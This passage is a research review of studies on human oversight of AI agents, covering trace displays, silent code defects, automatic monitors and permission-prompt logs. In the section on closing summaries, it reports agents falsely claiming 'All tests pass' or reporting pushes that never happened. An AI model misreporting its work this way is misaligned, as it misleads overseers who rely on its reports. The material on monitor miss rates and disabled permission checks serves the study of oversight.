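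Stopping earlier can help because an assumption that is obvious in one step can be hard to recognize in the final numbers, and a person who corrects it immediately doesn't have to work out what else it affected. Several of Pista's users said they caught things they would otherwise have missed, but they couldn't know what they would have found in a well-organized final review. In the currency task, people were also more suspicious after execution than before it.

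Sabouri and colleagues also regard people's greater trust in Pista as a benefit. One participant trusted it enough to check less thoroughly. Checking less would make sense if Pista's results were more accurate, but the two agents' results were about equally good. The researchers didn't measure whether people trusted correct results more than incorrect ones, so they can't show that the trust was well placed.

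Participants in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment often preferred to let the assistant finish and go back only if the answer looked wrong. The researchers suggest letting the assistant attempt the whole task first and then giving the person many places to intervene. *Plan-Then-Execute* similarly proposes that the agent first do a simulated run, so that the person can decide where to step in after seeing its plan and results. For changes that the system can hold in staging, this would let the person see a complete result and still correct individual decisions.

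### Several agents at once

A person who supervises several agents also has to decide which one to look at. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface for developers who run several coding agents at once. The interface helps the developer divide the work so that agents don't edit the same files, keeps a summary of each session, and has a dashboard that shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer. The developer still talks to each agent in its own window.

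Sixteen developers at one company each worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with only GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Each project had six tickets, or separate tasks, and a 20-minute limit. The ratings in this table are the developers' own, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
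| Time on task | 16.3 min | 13.8 min |
| Most agents used at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Effort of keeping track of agents | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Feeling in control | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Tickets finished per minute rose by 63 percent. Developers also found it less disruptive to switch between agents, and 14 of the 16 preferred ParallelPilot. But the differences in the last two rows, in trust, and in confidence about stepping in were not statistically significant. A developer who knows that an agent has stopped can go to its window, but still has to read the code to decide whether its approach is right.

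The tasks didn't require that reading. Long and colleagues left out code review and merging to concentrate on coordination. They checked that the reported changes were in the code but didn't count bugs, so the extra tickets may contain extra errors. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

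The developers' awareness was also self-reported. The drone experiment described earlier timed how long machines waited before their operator noticed a problem. A similar measure of the developers' response times would show whether they answered their agents sooner or only felt better informed.

Some developers worried that the dashboard spared them the effort of reconstructing each agent's progress, because that effort had reminded them what the agent was doing. With the automatic overview, one described "giving up my internal representation," and another, who preferred the old setup, reported thinking less hard. Pista's users learned more about the work by going through it step by step, whereas these developers could finish more work while knowing less about each part. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show how these changes in understanding affect later checking.

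### How much these experiments measured about errors

Only three of the five experiments recorded anything about whether people noticed errors, and each did so differently.

| | Evidence on error detection | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| *When Should Users Check?* | none reported | time, preference |
| *Plan-Then-Execute* | trust in correct and incorrect plans and results | task success, workload, confidence |
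| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | tasks wrongly declared finished | task success with hints, time, control, information overload |
| Sabouri and colleagues | problems found, with no total to compare against | task success, requests, understanding, control |
| Long and colleagues | none | tickets finished, time, effort, awareness, control |

Feeling in control is a poor substitute for the missing detection rates. People felt more in control with Pista and with the stepwise and phasewise assistants, but none of these experiments showed a reliable improvement in the finished work. ParallelPilot raised output without clearly changing how in control people felt.

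Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they would be with a good agent. Each participant in Zhou and colleagues' study supervised seven runs, six of which contained an error. Every task in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study contained one. The participants in that second study were experienced programmers, knew that their job was to find the assistant's mistakes, and had a researcher sitting beside them, but they still prematurely declared 31 of the 108 tasks finished.

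## Experiments on reviewing traces and finished work

A person who delegates a task to do something else comes back to a finished answer and a record of how the agent reached it. Experiments on this kind of review have compared ways of presenting the record. Most of them measured how many errors people caught, which few of the checkpoint experiments did.

### Errors missed with the standard trace

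Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI with its standard trace and ran three tasks at once, to imitate how people would use an agent while doing other work. The agent had to put a pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out the aquarium saving described at the start of this reference.

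After the person had a chance to correct the agent's work, the final result was still wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipe list and ten of twelve at the aquarium question.

In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent hadn't scrolled down to a section whose heading was already visible on the page. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

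A better trace would help with only some of these failures. The participants who noticed the estimated price needed the actual one, which the trace didn't contain. Others had doubts but accepted the work anyway. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it, and another knew that a recipe list was incomplete but thought it was "probably good enough." Because the error counts include mistakes that people saw and accepted, they don't measure how often people detected errors.

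### Three shorter displays

In the second study, participants only had to judge finished answers as correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. Eight of the 12 had also taken part in the first study. They used three kinds of summary, each linked to highlighted screenshots, with the full trace available beside it:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links from particular phrases to the screenshots that supported them.
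- The requirements display listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct. For the price of a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying a museum pass didn't want to bring guests.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers exposed | 39% | 52% | 65% |
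| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Times people turned to the original trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The ranking is uncertain because each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The flowchart's tasks may have had the hardest errors. The flowchart and the requirements display also differ by only six answers, 9 of 23 against 15 of 23. The researchers decided during the study to count "insufficient information" as correct for some tasks.

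Participants caught the most errors with the requirements display but also took the longest. The total time divided by the number of errors caught was about 25 minutes per error with the flowchart, 19 with the citations and 20 with the requirements. Those times include thinking aloud, and two thirds of the answers were wrong, so the time per error would be different in ordinary use.

On average, participants liked the requirements display best, by a small margin. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full Magentic-UI trace came first because of its detail.

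### Why a sensible process is persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that a high-level account of the process encourages this mistake because it hides how well the agent carried out each step. In the aquarium task, an outline of the steps looks the same whether the agent read the youth price or guessed it.

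Seeing the agent's process also helped people find errors. One participant noticed that the agent, which had to find places recommended by parents, had never read the reviews to check whether the reviewers had children. A flowchart can expose a missing step like this one, but it is much less useful for spotting a step that the agent did badly.

Leaving out the process caused different problems. One participant described the context in the requirements display as "very torn apart," and another couldn't see how its separate facts fitted into a decision. The citation display sometimes showed steps in a different order than the agent had followed. This bothered a participant who liked to look for an early error, because it would make everything that depended on it unreliable.

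Evidence, like a sensible process, could persuade people to accept a wrong answer. Some accepted one because they saw a screenshot for every criterion they could think of. Some didn't open all the screenshots for a claim.

This explanation of what misled participants comes from their own comments. The experiment can't confirm it, because participants never saw the same wrong answer with different displays. But it fits the results of *Plan-Then-Execute*, where people trusted flawed plans that were clear and logically organized.

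### The combined display

For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant steps and screenshots. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a red X meant that the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard trace and four with the new display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays.

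The last column of the table gives the difference between the averages in units of their typical spread, with a 95 percent interval.

| | Standard trace | New display | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
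| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, so the interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain. People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the interval for that difference also includes zero. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display. This is the only difference whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does. It is based on 11 missed errors with each display, and some people probably missed more than one.

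The percentages and confidence scores in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 percent) with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because participants rejected none of the right answers, compared with two when they used the standard trace.

The new display also made people's confidence less informative. With the standard trace, average confidence was 5.0 when people accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one. A company could have sent the less confident approvals to a second reviewer and expected to find more errors among them. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence would not have helped choose what to review again.

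Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers had prepared the display by hand to match the agent's trace, so any requirement the trace wrongly listed as met got a check mark. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

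A list of assumptions avoids part of the problem with check marks, because a person can often compare an assumption with something they already know. Magentic-UI assumed the family lived in Washington State when it priced passes for a children's museum, but assumed they didn't when it priced passes for the aquarium. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's resident price required ticking a box. The family would recognize the wrong assumption immediately if the software listed it. But the study didn't test assumptions separately from requirements, and software that produced the list automatically might leave out the assumption that mattered. Two participants suspected such omissions when a list was short or empty.

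### Checking the evidence on live web pages

HANSEL, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, shows the reviewer the web pages behind an agent's answer. The pages are live, so the reviewer can click and search on them, and they open with the agent's filters and search terms in place. In the 96 agent runs the researchers analyzed, the agent took an average of 12 steps, only 3 of which were needed to verify the answer. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages needed for verification.

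Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four and an ordinary display with links to sources for the other four. Both displays included the step-by-step trace.

| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Correct final answer when the agent was right | 89% | 96% |
| Time, when the final answer was correct | 168 s | 130 s |
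| Effort, out of 7 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The savings in time and effort and the rise in confidence were statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not. When the agent was wrong, people reached the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and in 17 of 28 without it. Reaching the right answer is a stricter test than detecting an error, because people had to correct the agent's answer as well as reject it.

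HANSEL saved time mainly because people no longer had to repeat the agent's search. With the ordinary display, they often retraced the agent's steps in their own browser. In half of the HANSEL reviews that ended with a correct answer, people never left the interface, compared with 5 percent of such reviews with the ordinary display. But repeating the search also checks the agent's work independently. People who stay inside HANSEL's interface depend on it to choose the right pages, and it found 86 percent of them. Some participants only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions, without checking whether those actions were right.

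The two research groups, working separately, both found that better organized evidence made review faster and people more confident but did not reliably improve accuracy. Both studies were small, so they could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

A larger experiment also found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by an AI model. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at that point in a program. The programmers correctly classified 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

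### Silent defects in working code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants had to decide what to check as well as whether the result was right. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect that passed the supplied checks. In the remaining two, the defect made those checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the supplied checks covered only basic functions.

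They fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 (79 percent) of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The billing task illustrates the stages at which checking can fail. The program had to calculate what each member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring canceled charges. The agent's version also ignored refunds, so if a member had paid $50 and received a $50 refund, it gave a total of $50 instead of zero.

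The faulty code passed the supplied checks, so a person had to look beyond them to catch the mistake, either by reading the code or by testing something specific to the task. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" wouldn't necessarily involve a refund. A test with a canceled charge would be more relevant, but the program handled canceled charges correctly. A test with a refund would produce a total of $50, which the person still had to recognize should have been zero. They then had to correct the code.

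Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 silent-defect tasks through these stages.

| Where checking ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Used only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most people who missed a defect had done some checking of their own, but the most common failure was never testing anything specific to the task, which left them with no evidence to interpret. A clearer display of the agent's steps might not have helped them. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could instead point out which requirements nobody has tested, though they didn't try this. In the billing task, a note that no test had included a refund would have shown people where to look.

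Success depended heavily on the task. People fixed the billing defect in 9 of 12 cases, but they fixed a defect in a class-scheduling program in only 1 of 12. The program was meant to merge overlapping bookings, but the agent's version also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became a single booking from 9 to 11. The overall rate of 39 percent is an average over six defects, and other defects could give a very different figure.

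Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time went into fixing the defects they found, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have exposed the missed ones. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

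Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. The rating was useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, since people used the scale differently. People who caught a defect spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a program that treated inactivity as inattention could mistake attentive people for inattentive ones. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably show whether someone had caught a defect.

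### How long people stay alert after an error

Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50 percent) when it came immediately after a visible failure by the agent, but in only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

This could mean that people became more careful after seeing the agent fail and relaxed again after a single success. But only six people had the correct task in between, and a few weak programmers could have lowered that group's results. Across all the task orders, people caught about as many silent defects before a visible failure as after one. The evidence that a failure makes people more careful is therefore weak, and a larger study is needed to check the low rate after a success in between.

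Feedback on missed errors may have had a longer-lasting effect. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. They had fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in that first round and fixed 51 percent in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before, but chose more revealing ones and interpreted the results better. Practice with the tasks could also explain some of the improvement. Average confidence hardly changed, from 4.2 to 4.1 out of 5.

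The study probably overstates how well people check, because two thirds of the tasks contained a defect. It may also understate how carefully people check work that matters to them, since one participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked serious work more carefully.

### What agents put in their closing summaries

When people don't read the trace, they often rely on the agent's closing summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the recorded actions in 5,851 coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

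A summary has to leave out most of the actions to be worth reading, so the low figure isn't a fault in itself. It matters more that a reader can check the claims that remain. About a third of them concerned outcomes, such as "All tests pass." In one session with that claim, the agent had only searched the text of the test files and never run the tests. In another, the agent reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no command that would have done so.

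Summaries also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely the further the agent departed from it. When the agent followed its plan, the summary resembled the log. The researchers measured this by sorting the steps in each plan, log and summary into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and comparing their order. If people accept wrong answers because the process seems reasonable, such summaries could make errors harder to catch, since a plan usually reads more sensibly than what actually happened. But the comparison is coarse, with only six types of step and about four claims per summary, and it doesn't establish that the claims were false.

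Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claim about an action to the logged action, and each claim about an outcome to the step that verified it. "All tests pass" would link to the test run and its output. If the agent had never run the tests, the software could mark the claim as unverified. Such a report would expose the false claim about tests but not the billing defect, because in that case the checks did run and pass. The researchers didn't test whether readers of linked summaries catch more errors.

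Making the links automatically is also hard. In 99 cases that simple matching couldn't settle, a human coder found support in the log for 36 claims, while an AI model found support for 66. The model was far more likely to credit the agent with work the log didn't support than to miss work it had done. Software that used such a model could link a false claim to the log and make it look supported.

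### Can an automatic monitor find what the agent left out?

An agent can also make an important choice without mentioning it at all. It might drop incomplete records from a dataset, for instance, and report only the final result. AgentMonBench tests whether a separate AI model, called a monitor, can find such choices and point to the evidence. In Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, eight models attempted its three tests, each with 100 examples:

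- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from the description of a software project. The monitor had to find choices in the code that the remaining description didn't settle.
- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to a program that contradicted its description but passed its existing tests. The monitor had to find the changes and explain their effects.
- In FeedbackTrace, they used real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only the session up to that point. It had to identify the choice that the user should have had a chance to confirm, and cite one or two pieces of evidence.

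The researchers also tested a way of organizing the evidence, called an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. It groups each request in a session with the agent's actions and responses, connects related groups and keeps links to the original record. Ordinary software builds the graph without an AI model.

In FeedbackTrace, monitors that read the raw record cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of sessions, depending on the model. With the graph, every model improved, and the range rose to 37 to 61 percent. For three models the researchers examined more closely, the average fell from 67 percent in the shortest third of sessions to 42 percent in the longest third. The graph added about 11 points in the longest sessions.

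Reviewers also failed when they had the necessary evidence. In every failure the researchers examined from those three models in FeedbackTrace, the monitor's input contained that evidence. The same was true of most failures in the other two tests. Some of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* produced output that revealed a defect but didn't recognize what it meant.

In the main FeedbackTrace test, the monitor was told that every session contained a choice worth reporting. In SilentSwap, it had to report exactly five changes. An ordinary supervisor has no such information, so Sun and colleagues ran a separate test in which half the examples contained nothing to report. The table shows the FeedbackTrace results with the graph. Its last column applies them to an invented set of 100 sessions, 10 of which contain a choice worth reporting.

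| Monitor | Sessions correctly flagged | Sessions wrongly flagged | Alerts in 100 sessions, 10 needing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 85, of which 9 correct |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 33, of which 6 correct |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 20, of which 5 correct |

GPT-5.6 Luna would miss very little, but a person would still have to look at almost every session. GLM-5.3 would save most of that work but miss nearly half of the important choices. These percentages are approximate because they come from 50 sessions of each kind. A flag counted as correct even if the monitor's explanation was wrong.

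FeedbackTrace is also limited as a test of oversight because the researchers found its examples through users' later objections. It therefore leaves out choices that nobody noticed, which are the ones people most need a monitor to catch.

Sun and colleagues also added the graph and a set of review instructions to Codex and tested it on five research tasks based on known failures. In one, Codex had to choose the best version of a classifier. One version, trained on 80 extra examples, scored 75 percent, against 72 for the original. Eight of those examples were altered copies of the data used for scoring, which gave that version an unfair advantage. Without the review, Codex recommended the new version and didn't mention the problem. With the review, Codex traced the extra examples to their source, reported the overlap and kept the original.

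The review exposed the important problem in all five tasks, while ordinary Codex exposed it in none. But Codex ran each task only once in each arrangement, and the researchers chose tasks with the kind of problem the review was meant to find. These cases show that such a report can contain what a person needs to know, but not how often it would in ordinary work.

No experiment in this section measured whether a monitor's report helps people catch more errors. Suppose a person alone catches 39 of 100 errors, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, and a monitor flags 54, the rate for GLM-5.3 above. If their misses are independent, and the person keeps checking as before and acts on every correct alert, together they catch 72. If the person looks only at the alerts and properly handles 70 percent of the correct ones, they catch 38, slightly fewer than the person would alone.

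The code reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments came closer to the second case, because they focused on the lines those comments covered. An experiment on monitors should therefore include errors that the monitor misses and compare how often people find them with and without its report.

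## Usage logs and code review records

Code-sharing websites and companies that run agents hold large records of people supervising real work, but nobody has marked the errors in them.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes logs from Claude Code and from the interface other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, but they could switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

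Anthropic attributes the extra interruptions to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, interrupting more often is a sign of active monitoring.

They could also be a side effect of turning off the prompts. Users who see permission prompts can stop Claude by refusing one, but without prompts they can only interrupt. If a turn brings up three prompts and the user refuses 3 percent of prompts, the rate Anthropic later reported across users, the user refuses something in about 9 percent of turns. Automatic approval removes those refusals, and a rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent of turns replaces fewer than half of them. If refusals don't count as interruptions, people may intervene less as they gain experience, even though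 they interrupt more.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent, and another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, people had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. If these percentages also apply to experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct something in only about 3 percent of turns.

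The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Part of the difference may come from comparing heavy users with casual ones, rather than from a change in anyone's habits. Rapid growth also makes trends in the overall averages hard to interpret, because an influx of beginners can keep an average flat while every individual user grows more trusting. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year.

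Among Anthropic employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, according to Claude's own grading of the sessions. Because a better agent needs fewer corrections, the drop doesn't show whether employees became less careful.

For agents that other companies had built, a person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 percent of nearly a million sampled calls appeared irreversible. If agents asked for approval only before irreversible calls, people would get about 8 requests per 1,000 calls. Reviewing these could take little time, provided the software recognizes irreversible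 calls before they run.

### When the agent stops to ask

Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent). It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21 percent), clarify a vague request (13 percent), ask for passwords or access (12 percent) and get approval (11 percent). Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

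Independent logs show far fewer questions than Anthropic's. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, which the researchers found surprisingly rare, and users interrupted it in 4.5 percent. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The two studies cover different groups of users and may also count different things as asking for clarification, since only some of the stops on Anthropic's list are questions about what the user meant.

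People objected after Claude had stopped ten times as often as they interrupted it. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt. Much of the supervision in these sessions therefore consisted of reviewing very small results and immediately giving the next instruction, which is very different from reviewing a day's work at once.

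An objection doesn't always mean the agent made an error, because the original request may have been unclear. Errors that nobody notices produce no objections. Developers who publish their logs may also be more careful than most, or more interested in testing what agents can do.

About 59 percent of the code that agents wrote ended up in the changes users saved to their projects. In sessions where the agent wrote practically all the saved code, the share was 65 percent. Baumann and colleagues note that the code could have been better or users could have checked it less. An automatic scan flagged 0.47 possible new security problems per 1,000 lines in these mostly agent-written sessions, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. This is consistent with people checking less, but the flagged problems are unconfirmed, and people may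 use agents for different kinds of projects.

### Refused actions and refused plans

In its August 2026 article on auto mode, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refused 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans Claude asked them to approve. Users who respond out of habit click approve, so the higher refusal rate for plans suggests that people engage more with them.

But a plan also gives people more to object to. Suppose a user objects to any single decision 3 percent of the time, the refusal rate for prompts, and a plan contains 16 independent decisions. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39 percent. The whole gap could therefore arise even if the user thinks no harder about each decision. Checking a plan would still be efficient, because the user considers 16 decisions in one sitting.

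People also have more opinions about plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. A user may refuse a sound plan because they prefer another design, have thought of a better idea or no longer want the feature. Refusing may also just be a convenient way to ask for a revision.

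None of this measures how often users catch flawed plans or harmful actions. If 20 of 100 plans are flawed and users refuse 39, those 39 could include all the flawed plans or none of them. The 3 percent refusal rate for actions has the same problem. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, people distrusted flawed and correct plans equally often, so frequent refusals may not be accurate. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative about detection because Anthropic knew which command was dangerous.

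The refusal rate for actions also leaves out people who have stopped seeing the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command that started Python, for example, and a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. The 97 percent approval rate therefore covers only the prompts left after users had removed many they found tiresome.

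OpenAI found similar rules among its own employees, a sizable minority of whom let Codex run any command beginning with "python." Trębacz and colleagues also give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

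These numbers measure how many interruptions the reviewer prevents, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. OpenAI also ran the reviewer on actions that people had already approved, and it approved 99.1 percent of them. This is a fair test of whether the reviewer disrupts ordinary work, but it would be a poor test of safety because a reviewer that repeated people's mistakes would score well.

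Users' knowledge of the subject may matter as much as the kind of prompt. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found clear evidence of eventual success in 4 percent of those with novice users and 15 percent of those with experts. Novices abandoned 19 percent of troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. However, the comparison is partly circular, because Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude.

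### Who reviews agent-written pull requests

Code-sharing sites keep a more public record of final review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. It also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same repositories (each holds one project's code and its history).

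| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 20,621 | 2,781 | 1,924 |
| Reviewed by agents only | 7,625 | 3,939 | 1,932 |
| Reviewed by people only | 1,316 | 552 | 920 |
| Reviewed by both | 4,034 | 2,344 | 798 |
| Share with any human review | 16% | 30% | 31% |

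Of the 12,975 agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, agents alone reviewed 59 percent, people alone 10 percent, and both 31 percent. The paper's text gives 40.34 percent for the last group, but that doesn't match its counts.

In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing almost the same share of each, so the low overall figure in the first column doesn't show that people generally neglect agents' code. That figure comes from the remaining repositories, where a person left a review on only about 10 percent of agent-written pull requests. Some of these repositories may belong to developers who work alone with an agent and have no colleague to review its code.

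A missing review doesn't mean that nobody read the code. A maintainer who studies every line and merges the change without comment adds no review to these counts, while a glance followed by "lgtm" ("looks good to me") adds one. Duma and colleagues tried to separate substantive comments from such brief remarks but couldn't do it reliably, so they put both in one category.

Measures of human review could count instructions to agents separately, such as a request to fix a failing test. In the shared repositories, these instructions made up 26 percent of people's comments on agent-written pull requests and 2 percent of their comments on human-written ones. Some of what counts as human review of agents' code is therefore people assigning agents more work, although a person may need to read the code carefully to know what to ask for.

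Rahman and colleagues note in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that these records also usually omit the reasons behind a decision. In their survey, 44 percent of reviewers said they would typically block an AI-written change if they couldn't verify part of it in time, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one. On GitHub, a pull request that a reviewer has blocked for this reason can look the same as one nobody has read yet.

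### What the reviews lead to

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* gives more detail on the reviews themselves, covering 278,790 conversations about particular blocks of code in 300 projects. A person started the review of agent-written code in only 6,519 of them. Agents started another 928 reviews of agent-written code, and in 872 of those the agent was reviewing its own work. An agent that overlooked a rule while writing the code may well overlook it again while reviewing.

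When people reviewed human-written code, 47.6 percent of conversations led directly to a related change in the merged code, compared with 17.5 percent for agent-written code. The two figures cover different parts of a conversation, so the gap doesn't show that agents ignore their reviewers. The method groups consecutive comments by people into one stage. When both author and reviewer are people, that stage usually contains their whole discussion. When the author is an agent, the stage ends at the agent's first reply, and two thirds of conversations continued beyond that point. Among those that ended there, about half led to a change, similar to the rate for human-written code.

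Some of the longer exchanges were wasteful. In one, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent promised it would, then explained that it couldn't create pull requests, and the conversation ran to 16 turns.

The same study shows how much agents give developers to read when they work as code reviewers. Agents made 88,011 specific suggestions for changing code, mostly code written by people, and developers adopted 16.6 percent of them. Developers adopted 56.5 percent of the 25,673 suggestions from human reviewers. Each group therefore contributed about 14,500 adopted changes, but agents made about five unadopted suggestions for each adopted one, while people made fewer than one.

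A suggestion can be useful even if the developer doesn't adopt it. The researchers examined 383 agent suggestions that had received a reply but that developers hadn't adopted. In 29 percent of cases the suggested code was wrong, but in 24 percent the developer had used a different fix, so the agent may have pointed to a real problem. The adoption rate therefore doesn't measure how accurately agents detect errors.

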